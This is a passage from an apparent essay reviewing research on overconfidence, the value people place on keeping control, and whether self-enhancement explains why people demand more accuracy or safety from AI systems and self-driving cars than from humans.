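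In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) measured the problem directly. They asked 610 people in Amsterdam and Munich to state their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. One group faced the usual choice between a bet on the quiz and a random draw, and stating a higher chance made the prize depend more on the quiz and less on the draw. For the other group, a bet on a memory task they had already done replaced the draw, with the odds adjusted to make it worth the same. Because this group was betting on itself either way, a preference for doing so gave them no reason to exaggerate their chance on the quiz.

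People in the first group put their chances at 64.2% on average and people in the second at 54.5%, when the correct average was 50%. At least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence was therefore exaggeration that people didn't believe.

Benoît and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much people value winning through their own performance. Let $\pi$ be a person's real belief, $C$ the extra value of winning by doing well, as a fraction of the value of the prize, and $N$ the pull towards saying flattering things about oneself. The chances that the person will state under the two methods are:

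$$p_{\text{usual}} = \pi(1+C) + N, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \pi + \frac{N}{1+C}$$

The first is $1+C$ times the second, so $1+C$ is 64.2 divided by 54.5, or about 1.18. Winning the prize by doing well is therefore worth about 18% more to people than winning it by luck. Someone who believes they have a 50% chance of finishing in the top half would state 59%, even with no wish to flatter themselves.

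This weakens the best evidence for overplacement. In the earlier experiment by Benoît, Dubra and Moore, which used the usual method, students gave themselves an average 67% chance of finishing in the top half. If they also exaggerated by 18%, they really believed their chance was about 57%, and they would have overplaced themselves by five to seven points instead of 15 to 17. Some overplacement probably remains, since the average of 54.5% under the new method is also significantly above 50%.

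A taste for control can also look like overconfidence. This may have happened in the study by Owens and colleagues, who used the usual method to find out what people believed. Imagine someone who gives themselves a 50% chance and their partner 55%, but values winning through their own answer 18% more. They will state 59% for themselves and then bet on themselves. In the data, they look like an overconfident person choosing the better bet, when they know it is the worse one. Benoît and colleagues repeated part of the quiz experiment with both methods and found that the usual one raised people's stated chances by three points. The control premium that Owens and colleagues measured may therefore be too low.

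"Control" may also be the wrong word for what people want in these bets. In a second experiment, Benoît and colleagues paid some people for finishing in the *bottom* half. If people liked any bet on their own performance, this group should have overstated its chance of doing badly, but it gave itself about the same chance of finishing in the top half as everyone else. They conclude that people like being paid for doing well and dislike being paid for doing badly. This result alone would also fit people having neither feeling, so the conclusion depends on the first experiment. If they are right, part of the control premium in betting experiments is closer to pride than to a wish to decide.

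People may also want control partly because they overrate their own abilities. William Klein and Ziva Kunda argued in 1994, in *Exaggerated Self-Assessments and the Preference for Controllable Risks*, that this helps explain why people prefer risks they can control. Someone who would rather drive than be driven may say they like to be in control, when their real reason is that they think they are the safer driver. A survey can help separate these motives by asking people for their beliefs, as Owens and colleagues did, but not by asking only whether they would rather drive.

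### Delegating to AI

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offered people only algorithms, so some participants may have been avoiding algorithms rather than trying to keep control. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, offered the same people both an AI agent and a human one, in two experiments on hiring and forecasting. People delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

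Under the acceptance rule, the extra margin that people demand of machines was negative here, meaning that they demanded less of a machine than of another human. They were reluctant to delegate to either, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that this was because people generally prefer to decide for themselves. That fits the results, but overconfidence could also explain them, since someone who hears that an agent does better may still expect to beat it.

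People don't always resist delegating to algorithms. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value. Fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would have chosen themselves.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, compared how much people care about control with how much they care about results. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm, each of which varied in how good its results were and whether it left the participant the final say. The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor explained, adding together the figures for the human and the algorithm.

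| Experiment | People | Explained by results | Explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 211 | 46% | 3% |
| Investing, with £1 of real money | 210 | 46% | under 1% |
| Dating, imagined | 210 | 18% | 28% |

Control hardly mattered for investing but mattered more than accuracy for dating. In the dating experiment, participants strongly preferred a matchmaker that left them the final say over one that didn't, whether it was the human or the algorithm. They slightly preferred humans in that experiment, but participants in the investing experiments showed no clear preference for humans.

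The percentages depend on the options that Schaap and colleagues offered. The good investment returned 21% and the bad one 3%, a gap that would outweigh most people's wish for control. With returns of 10% and 9%, control might have mattered much more. The dating result is harder to explain away because the gap was also large, with the better matchmaker right 95% of the time and the worse one 75%.

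In a more recent experiment, *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a language model set up to play the game better than humans do. The AI was an adviser that suggested offers in one game, a coach that commented on the player's own offers in another, and a delegate that could make offers itself in a third. Players could always ignore it. 44% of players preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate, but only access to the delegate significantly increased groups' total gains. With the adviser and the coach, players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and went back to trading much as they did without help.

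The study doesn't show how much, if anything, people paid to keep control. The evidence that individuals gained from delegating was only suggestive, and much of the benefit went to others, since delegates' offers raised the gains of players who weren't using the AI by 21.6%. A player who turned down the delegate may have given up little of their own money. They may also have preferred the adviser because it was more fun to use.

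People may not need much control to be satisfied. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) paid people to accurately forecast outcomes such as students' test scores. They could use their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. They were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. The size of the adjustment they were allowed to make mattered little.

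This last result helps to separate the two explanations. Being allowed a tiny adjustment was enough to win people over, which suggests that many of them wanted some part in the forecast, however small. If they had refused the algorithm because they thought they could correct its mistakes, they should have wanted to make large corrections. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) found something similar without an algorithm. People preferred to be paid for their own answers rather than a partner's, but this preference disappeared when the alternative was a random draw between the two.

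In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Many wanted AI to do much of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional work. They were answering about imagined situations, so their answers don't show what people would give up to keep the final say.

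### Is it a mistake to pay for control?

Owens and colleagues distinguish between losing money because of a false belief and losing it because of a preference. False beliefs make people worse off by their own standards, but it is less clear that preferences do. Someone who cooks a mediocre dinner because they enjoy cooking isn't making a mistake by skipping a better meal at a restaurant. On this view, an economist who counts only the money leaves out the value people get from keeping control.

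The view is more convincing if people know what they give up to keep control. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think their participants did, because their estimates of how often they had delegated correctly were right on average. But individual estimates correlated only weakly with the truth (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains). People can also know that they often choose badly about when to delegate without knowing that they keep control too often. In the quiz experiment, people took worse bets mostly when these cost them little, which looks more like an ordinary preference than confusion.

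Control also has practical uses that these experiments leave out. People often know their own needs better than an adviser does, and they learn from making decisions. *Autonomy by Design*, a philosophical paper, argues that AI decision support can affect people's ability to make skilled judgments and to form their own values. A doctor who lets an AI system read every scan may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong, so it could be worthwhile for the doctor to read some scans, even if they make more mistakes than the system. People also have reasons for keeping control that are unrelated to accuracy. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, those who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less keen to automate it.

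But none of these uses applies to the coloured shapes, where people still paid even though there was no pattern to learn, no personal need for the algorithm to misunderstand and no skill to keep up. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that valuing choice is a rule of thumb that usually works well but can lead to serious mistakes. Korting's participants gave reasons suggesting that they overestimated the value of being able to decide. If so, at least part of the premium comes from a mistaken belief. And if a random draw or a tiny adjustment is enough to satisfy people, they may be paying a lot for something they could have had almost for free.

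Who bears the loss also matters. Someone who manages their own savings and would rather earn a little less than hand them to an algorithm is giving up their own money. A doctor who overrules a more accurate AI system because they like to decide is risking the patient's health. An official who uses a legal right to override such a system for the same reason is also putting others at risk if they depend on the decision. The doctor's enjoyment of deciding is a real benefit to the doctor, but it gives the patient no reason to accept the added risk.

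## Does overrating oneself mean overrating humans?

If people overrate humans in general as well as themselves, machines have to beat a standard that real humans don't meet. The human standard could become too high in at least four ways.

When asked whether an AI translates better than a person, people may answer the easier question of whether it translates better than they do. They may also project, using their own ability as a clue to other people's, so that some of their error about themselves carries over to their view of others. They may judge the AI against an ideal person who never mistranslates anything. Or they may favour humans because humans are their own group.

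Only substitution and projection begin with people overrating themselves. A modest person can still hold an AI to an ideal or side with humans against machines. Evidence that people do either would help explain a human standard that is too high, but it wouldn't show that self-enhancement raised it.

### Overplacement makes other people look worse

The usual evidence for the thesis is overplacement, but people can overplace themselves by underrating everybody else. Let $O$ be the amount by which someone overestimates their own score, $H$ the amount by which they overestimate the average person's, and $P$ their overplacement, measured here in points of score instead of rank. Overplacement is the difference between the two errors, $P = O - H$, so

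$$H = O - P$$

For any given level of overestimation, more overplacement means a lower human standard, which counts against the thesis. The thesis can still hold, because overestimation can be larger than overplacement. Suppose everyone is right 90% of the time. Someone who believes that they are right 95% of the time and that other people are right 92.5% of the time overrates themselves by 5 percentage points and others by 2.5.

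Moore and Healy's account of overconfidence predicts when the human standard will be too high. In the notation used earlier, the error in judging other people is $H = (1-b)(\mu - x)$, where $\mu$ is the expected score, $x$ is the actual score and $b$ is the weight on new evidence about others. The table adds an imaginary machine to the two quizzes on which everyone expected to score 5 out of 10.

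| Quiz | Real human score | Believed own score | Believed score of others | Machine's score | How the machine compares with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | Looks better, is worse |
| Hard | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Looks worse, is better |

On the hard quiz, people judge the machine against an inflated human standard even though they rate themselves below average, so the inflation doesn't come from overrating themselves.

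### What people believe about themselves, others and AI

In a trivia experiment from January 2023, people rated themselves below both other people and AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes how 203 online workers in the United States answered 16 sets of 12 questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The third of workers who were never told anyone's score expected another person to get 0.8 more questions right than they had, and an AI system to get 3.0 more.

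If the other person was about as good as they were, these workers underplaced themselves by 0.8 points. By the equation above, they then overrated other people by 0.8 points more than they overrated themselves. On trivia, at least, this human standard did not stop them from expecting far more of the AI systems, even though Kelly and colleagues had picked language models with scores similar to the human players'. The remaining workers saw the real scores after every set, and after 16 sets they still rated the stronger AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans.

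A study of lie detection gave a different result. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for the others. Afterwards, the participants compared the AI with themselves and with the average human on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (the human is better), where 5.5 would be a tie.

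| Accuracy of the AI | Average human compared with the AI | Oneself compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 6.67 | 6.51 |
| 89% | 6.06 | 5.95 |

Earlier research found that ordinary people spot lies at about chance, and police officers do hardly better. It is therefore a large mistake to think that the average human beats a lie detector that is right 89% of the time. This is a clear case of what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. But the participants didn't rate themselves above the average human. If anything, they rated themselves slightly below, as Moore and Healy's account predicts for a difficult task.

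The result calls for some caution. A person who thinks humans and the AI are tied has to choose 5 or 6, so an average of 6.06 is only a slight lean towards humans. Loconte and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember the AI's accuracy, but those who remembered the figure may not have believed it. The AI also expressed high or low confidence roughly at random, which may have made it look unreliable. And people gave their ratings after the task, so those who had often overruled the AI may have been justifying those decisions.

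Loconte and colleagues suggest that people resisted the AI partly because they overrated their own ability. People who thought they were better than the AI changed its verdicts more (a correlation of 0.34), and so did people who thought the average human was better (0.29). But when the researchers added these beliefs to their main statistical model, the pattern of resistance stayed the same. The experiment doesn't establish that these beliefs cause people to overrule the AI.

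### Do people judge others by themselves?

People use themselves as a guide to others, at least when they predict choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), 300 Americans made decisions about money, such as how much to risk on an investment or give to a stranger, and then predicted what other people had chosen. Depending on the problem, predictions were 0.22 to 0.59 units higher for each extra unit in the person's own choice. Some of this is reasonable, since a person's own choice is evidence about what people choose.

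Yet the average predictions were close to the truth. Participants gave away an average of 20 out of 100 tokens and predicted that others would give 24. In a game where players could cooperate or betray each other, 55% cooperated and the average prediction was 56%. Because people projected their own behavior onto others, generous people expected too much generosity and selfish people too little, but these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

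Errors about skill may not cancel out like this. If most people overestimate themselves, they all project in the same direction. Suppose that people's estimates of others put a weight $\rho$ on what they believe about themselves and the rest on the truth about others. Then, averaged over everyone,

$$H = \rho \times O$$

If the weights that He and colleagues found for choices also applied to skill, people who overestimated their own accuracy by five percentage points would overestimate other people's by about one to three points. That would be enough to turn some people against an AI that is slightly better than the humans it would replace. Applying these weights to skill is a guess, though. And on easy tasks, where people tend to underestimate their own scores, projection would lower the human standard.

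In the trivia experiment, people's estimates of others rose and fell with their estimates of themselves, while their expectations of AI changed much less. So an inflated view of oneself could raise the human standard while barely changing the expected performance of AI, as the thesis requires. However, He and colleagues found that people projected their choices onto an AI chatbot about as strongly as onto other people. Participants seem to have assumed that a chatbot choosing on a person's behalf would want roughly what they wanted.

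Projection may also affect how well people think they understand a decision. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when both are equally opaque to them. They argued that this happens partly because people project their own idea of how to make the decision onto other humans more than onto algorithms. For example, someone who imagines how they would read a scan may feel they know how a radiologist reads it.

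This is direct evidence that people favour human decision-makers because they project something of themselves onto them. But the error is in how well people think they understand the decision-maker, not in how accurate they think the decision-maker is. A patient can feel that they understand a radiologist and still know that the radiologist misses more tumours than the AI. In the acceptance rule, the illusion would then increase the extra margin that people demand of machines, while their estimate of human performance could still be accurate.

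The evidence is mostly against substitution. Kelly and colleagues fitted three statistical models to the estimates of the workers who saw real scores. One model assumed that people use a single picture of ability for themselves and the other player, which is close to what substitution means. It predicted the workers' next estimates of another person less accurately than random guessing would have. When the other player was human, the best model assumed that people start from their own ability and add or subtract a difference, which is closer to projection. When the other player was an AI, the best model treated people's picture of their own ability and their picture of the AI's as separate.

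Those workers could see that the other player's scores differed from their own, so they had good reason to stop treating the two as the same. A person answering a survey about "humans" has no such feedback and may well think of themselves. The lie-detection ratings, in which people rated themselves and the average human almost equally, fit that explanation. They also fit projection, or people giving similar answers to two similar questions in a row.

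### People see bias in everyone but themselves

If people extended their good opinion of themselves to all humans, they should see less bias in human decisions than in algorithmic ones. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) found that people saw less bias in their own decisions than in algorithmic ones, but not in other people's decisions.

Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings from useful details, such as star ratings, and details that should have been irrelevant, such as a photograph or a name suggesting the host's race. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much race, age or gender had influenced the results. They saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings. This held even when the ratings labeled as the algorithm's were actually their own, and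 also when they could earn a bonus for agreeing with another participant who had judged the same decisions.

But participants saw just as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so the double standard favored only themselves. Morewedge's explanation in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* is that people judge their own fairness by looking for biased thoughts, and usually find none. They can't inspect the thoughts of another person or an algorithm, so they look at the decisions, where bias is easier to see.

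A manager with this blind spot would resist an algorithm that took over their hiring decisions, believing it to be more biased than they are. An applicant would see no reason to prefer the manager. This illustrates the counter-argument, since the manager overrates themselves without overrating other humans. However, the example concerns bias, and people might judge others' skill more generously than their fairness.

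### Wanting fewer errors than anyone makes

In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked 3,086 people, representative of adults in Germany, how many errors they expected and, separately, how many they would accept. One question was about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Respondents estimated how many out of 100 people at risk of reoffending it would miss, and gave the highest number of misses they would accept. Other questions covered false alarms, job applicants, healthy living and credit scores. On every topic except credit scores, half of the respondents answered about computer programs and half about human experts.

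People expected both experts and algorithms to make errors in about 20% to 30% of cases, with no general difference between the two. The differences within particular fields were small and varied in direction. Respondents expected a hiring program to overlook 4.6 fewer suitable applicants per hundred than a personnel manager would, but they expected a program that judges whether someone lives healthily to make one or two more mistakes per hundred than a human would.

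This is the largest study here that compares the expected accuracy of humans and AI, and it found no general advantage for humans. The researchers had no error rates for the experts, so the study doesn't show whether respondents' estimates for them were right. They did have error rates for COMPAS, and 61% of respondents overrated its accuracy. If human experts are no better than COMPAS at predicting reoffending, respondents probably overrated them too. But respondents rated both about the same, so this mistake wouldn't have favoured humans in the comparison.

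The accepted error rates were much lower, at about 5% to 7%. For algorithms, they were 14 to 21 percentage points below the expected rates. So people set a standard that they don't believe current systems meet, but they set roughly the same standard for experts. Hardly anyone thought that experts or programs were perfect. The standard seems to reflect a wish for fewer errors rather than a false belief about how few errors humans make, so showing people accurate figures on human performance might not change it. Rebitschek and colleagues also found that people who expected more errors accepted more, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43, so the standard depends partly on what people think is realistic.

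Respondents faced no consequences for saying that only five errors in a hundred are acceptable, and the survey had no question about what should happen if nobody could meet that limit. In practice, the same limit may restrict AI more than people. Human experts keep their jobs even when the public thinks they make too many mistakes, while a new AI system needs somebody's approval. An equal standard could therefore block an AI that makes fewer errors than the expert who stays in the job.

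People over 29 set limits that allowed humans one or two more errors per hundred than algorithms, but younger people allowed algorithms about four more than humans. Loyalty to our own species alone would not easily explain this age difference.

### Taking the human side

The evidence for group loyalty comes mainly from the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes one of their surveys, in which 200 people rated how capable humans and AI are on 20 traits. They rated humans higher on all 20, including doing computations and remembering things, where computers might be expected to score higher. The gap was small on those traits and large on others, such as having a sense of humour or feeling love.

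Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated distinctively human traits, such as morality and personality, as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had also expected these readers to play down the traits that humans share with AI, such as logic, but the readers didn't. People who hear that machines are catching up seem to put more value on what machines lack. That might lead them to judge an AI doctor on warmth when they would once have judged it on diagnoses, but the participants didn't judge an AI doctor or estimate how well humans do anything. The data were also collected before ChatGPT made language models familiar, as Santoro and Monin point out in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

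People who believe only humans are creative react most negatively to AI art, according to research reviewed in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026). This is consistent with loyalty to humans as a group, but they may care more about who made a picture than how good it is. AI also doesn't always make humans seem special. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines seem to have social and emotional abilities, people can come to see human employees as less human and treat them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that humans lack.

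In medicine, the preference for humans is strong. TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports that only 17% of people surveyed said they trust AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. Their answers about trust don't show whether they were loyal to humans, had an inflated view of doctors, correctly judged the AI they had used, or valued a doctor's ability to explain a diagnosis and be held accountable for it.

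### Which route has support?

The ideal standard has the most direct support, since people openly ask for fewer errors than they expect from either experts or algorithms. But it doesn't depend on self-enhancement, and people apply it to humans too. Group loyalty has some support as a reason people value human traits and human work, but very little as a reason they overestimate human accuracy.

Projection is the best candidate for linking self-image to the human standard. People clearly use themselves to predict others. They may also project an inflated view of their own skill onto others and reject better AI systems as a result. This inference is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Substitution is still conjecture. The lie-detection study found the inflated human standard that the thesis predicts, but not the overplacement that is supposed to explain it.

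An experiment could test projection by correcting people's beliefs about themselves. Participants would estimate their own accuracy, the average person's and an AI's on the same task, then half would see their own results. If those who learned that they had overrated themselves also lowered their estimate of the average person, and then became more willing to let the AI replace somebody else, self-enhancement would have been raising the human standard. If they became more willing to let the AI replace only themselves, self-enhancement would not have been raising that standard. Driving would be a natural task to use because Agarwal and colleagues have already asked people about themselves, other drivers and automated cars.

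## How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Researchers have asked drivers how safely they drive and how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they used one. If people compare the car with an inflated view of their own driving, those who rate themselves higher should require a safer car, and they should accept a less safe one when they become less confident in their driving. Surveys support the first prediction, but a large experiment did not support the second.

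*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) found that most American drivers in an online sample rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they thought they were themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. According to the radio programme The Loh Down on Science, the 500 or so participants wanted the cars to drive as safely as the top 1% of human drivers.

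The answer about public roads is the most surprising. Someone deciding whether to ride in a self-driving car has a reason to compare it with their own driving. But most self-driving cars on public roads would replace other drivers, whom the respondents generally considered worse than themselves. Respondents may have used their own driving as the standard for "a human driver". Or they may have wanted near-perfect cars regardless of how they rated themselves, since a car in the top 1% would be safer than almost everyone considers themselves to be.

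### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Requiring self-driving cars to be extremely safe could lead to more deaths if it delays cars that are already safer than human drivers. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared the effects of allowing self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. They projected that allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start preventing deaths sooner, and the data they collected on the road would help engineers improve them faster.

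This projection predated any large robotaxi service, and it depended on people using the cars. It could also prove wrong if people used them too much. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon imagines human drivers who kill seven people in a billion miles and self-driving cars that kill five. If people travel twice as far because the cars are pleasant, deaths rise from seven to ten.

### Two national surveys

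Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, wanted to know how many people would ride in a car only 10% safer than average. In their first survey, they asked 1,745 Americans what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. They also asked how safe a ride-hailing driver would have to be, on the same scale, before the respondents would accept a ride. The driver was a self-driving car for half of the respondents and a human for the other half. The order of the two questions was random.

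The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Only 11% of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

The scale did not let drivers rate themselves below average. The lowest rating, zero, meant that the number of accidents would stay the same, so someone who causes twice as many accidents as average could rate themselves no lower than average. People who were unsure could guess too high but not too low, which pushes the average rating up even if nobody is vain. Shariff and colleagues also suspect that many people misread the question and gave their rank among drivers instead.

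Even people who understood the question might have been right to give a high number. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of drivers cause 70% of accidents. The other 80% cause 30%, so their accident rate is 0.375 times the average. If everyone drove like them, 62.5% of accidents would disappear. Most drivers could then truthfully give an answer close to the survey's average of 63%. They would also be right to think that a car only 10% safer than average would drive less safely than they do.

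The second survey fixed the scale by asking 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76% and the average was 72%. If people were reporting their expected rank, they clearly overplaced themselves, because the average should have been 50%. But if they meant that they had an even chance of being at least that good, then under the limit described earlier, up to 48% of them could rationally put themselves in the top 24%. Half did, barely more than the limit allows.

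In both surveys, people who rated themselves as safer drivers demanded more safety. The table gives the odds that people who rated themselves above a given safety level would accept a driver at that level, as a multiple of the odds for people who did not. The figures are calculated from the regressions that Shariff and colleagues report. A figure of 1 would mean that self-ratings made no difference.

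| Driver's safety level | First survey, self-driving car | First survey, human driver | Second survey, self-driving car | Second survey, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

In the second survey, self-ratings had a much weaker link with people's demands on cars than with their demands on human drivers. If half of the more modest group would accept a driver at some level, odds of 0.58 mean that about 37% of the other group would, and odds of 0.14 mean about 12%. The difference between cars and human drivers was statistically significant at all three levels. However, the survey's question about cars was confusing. It began by asking about buying a car and gave examples of the lifetime risk of dying in a crash, but people had to answer with the percentage of drivers a car should beat before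 they would ride in it.

### What two sliders can show

The same people rated their own driving and said how safe a self-driving car should be, in the same survey, on sliders from 0 to 100. A correlation between the two answers shows that people who rate their driving highly also tend to demand safer cars, but not that the first causes the second. Some people move every slider further to the right, and some may repeat their first number because they have no better idea. A cautious person may drive carefully and want a careful car for the same reason. Someone who dislikes self-driving cars may rate their own driving highly to justify refusing one.

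The correlation also doesn't show a bias. Safer drivers have less to gain from a self-driving car, so they should demand more of it, and Shariff and colleagues had no driving records to show who was safe. The surveys show that the average self-rating is probably too high, but not which people are refusing a self-driving car because they overrate their own driving.

### Telling people about the bias

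In May 2018, Shariff and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,925 online workers to test cause and effect. Half first read about the better-than-average effect, with driving safety as one of the examples. Everyone then ranked their own safety among drivers and, on the next page, gave the lowest safety rank at which they would accept a ride. As in the surveys, a random half answered about a self-driving car and the rest about a human driver.

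Reading about the bias lowered people's average self-rating from 72.5 to 60.6. It also lowered the safety they demanded of human drivers, but it had no detectable effect on what they demanded of self-driving cars (p = 0.16). Shariff and colleagues had predicted that both would fall.

The change in how safe people wanted self-driving cars to be wasn't statistically significant. There may still have been a real effect, but it was probably small. The reported test statistics imply that self-ratings fell by about 0.6 standard deviations and the level of safety demanded of human drivers by about 0.5. A fall of more than about 0.2 for self-driving cars is hard to reconcile with the reported statistics.

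Under the acceptance rule, if people were comparing the car with themselves, a 12-point fall in their self-rating should have lowered the level of safety they demanded by about 12 points. That level could have stayed the same if the extra margin they want from machines grew by the same amount, but a simpler explanation is that it didn't depend much on their self-rating. Shariff and colleagues accept that self-ratings may have little causal effect on how safe people want self-driving cars to be.

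The averages fit this explanation. Across both groups, people rated themselves at about the 67th percentile and wanted a human driver to be at the 68th, but they wanted a self-driving car to be at the 79th. They seem to have wanted a human driver about as good as they thought they were, and to have based their higher standard for the car on something other than their self-ratings.

The experiment does not fully rule out the thesis. Participants read only a general warning about overconfidence, and seeing their own records of crashes and near misses might change what they want from a car. Some may have lowered their self-ratings just to look modest, though that wouldn't easily explain why they also asked less of human drivers. The timing may also have affected the results, since an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona two months earlier. In polls by the American Automobile Association,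 the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

None of the three studies measured how safe people think the average driver is. The first survey used the average driver as the zero point of its scale, and the other two asked people for ranks, which don't measure how often an average driver crashes. So even a strong effect of self-ratings would have shown only that people overrate themselves when they judge a car, not that they overrate human drivers in general.

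### Automation for other people

Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found in *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* that people preferred less automation for themselves than for other drivers. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans and found the same preference when they repeated the study with 193 people.

The car industry rates automation from level 0, which is none, to level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere. *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the research, reports that people on average chose level 2 for themselves and level 3 for others. A level 2 car can steer within its lane and control its speed, while a level 3 car also monitors the road and reacts to it. In a second experiment, with 803 people, the average preference for riding in a fully automated car was 40 out of 100 for themselves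 and 52 for others.

Agarwal, De Freitas and Morewedge (2024) report in the *Harvard Business Review* that people thought automated cars were safe and trustworthy but still considered themselves better drivers than both the cars and other motorists. Harvard Business School's *A Major Roadblock for Autonomous Cars* (2024) reports that about 77% of participants rated themselves superior to automated vehicles, "while 60 percent thought other people were worse". If "worse" means worse than the automated car, the usual ranking was oneself, then the car, then other drivers. But it may mean worse than oneself, in which case the figure doesn't show whether people rated the car above other drivers.

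In either case, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer if it would replace their own driving than if it would replace somebody else's. This supports the claim that overrating themselves makes people resist automation, but counts against the claim that it inflates their view of humans in general.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to people's high opinion of themselves, because people rated themselves more highly than other drivers while their view of the car's abilities stayed much the same. But the experimenters didn't change anyone's opinion of themselves, so other differences between oneself and others could also contribute. For example, people who like to be in control give that up only when their own car is automated. People may also want others to have automated cars because a stranger's bad driving could kill them.

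A low opinion of other drivers doesn't seem to be enough to make people favour AI. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) analysed a national Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Those who worried more about local driving were slightly more favourable to AI as a driver than their general attitude to AI would suggest. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which almost cancelled this out. These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what would happen if people's opinion of human drivers changed.

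### Distrust, control and responsibility

Distrust might explain more of the safety people demand of self-driving cars than their ratings of their own driving do. In *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, participants in China and South Korea wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which would mean eliminating 75% to 80% of accidents. Even when the researchers described the two kinds of vehicle as equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving one, and lower trust explained this better than negative feelings did. When researchers tested East Asians and Westerners in the same study, East Asians showed a much smaller better-than-average effect. If self-enhancement were the main reason for high demands, people in China and South Korea should therefore be easier to satisfy than Westerners.

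A wish for control could also lead people to reject safe cars. In a poll by Tech Brew (2021), 59% of Americans said they would feel at least somewhat safe in the driver's seat of a fully autonomous car, but only 48% said the same of the passenger seat. The car would drive itself in either case, although some people may have imagined that they could take control if they were in the driver's seat.

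But control can't easily explain why people demanded more of a self-driving car than of a human driver in the experiment by Shariff and colleagues. They would have been passengers in both cases, though a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down. In a 2017 Pew poll that the same researchers cite, 42% of people who were reluctant to ride in a self-driving car gave lack of trust as a reason, 30% gave safety, and only 9% gave their enjoyment of driving.

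People may also react more strongly to harm caused by something meant to protect them, which psychologists call betrayal aversion. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found in 2003 that people would award fire victims more in damages if a smoke alarm had started the fire than if a refrigerator had. Some also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The experiments weren't about cars, but by analogy, someone might refuse a self-driving car that prevents many crashes but occasionally causes one they would have avoided.

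Self-driving car crashes get more attention because the cars are new. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and according to Shariff and colleagues, none of the other deaths received nearly as much attention as the one in the Uber crash. If people demand such safe self-driving cars because the cars are unfamiliar, they should demand less as they see more of them, even if they rate their own driving the same as before.

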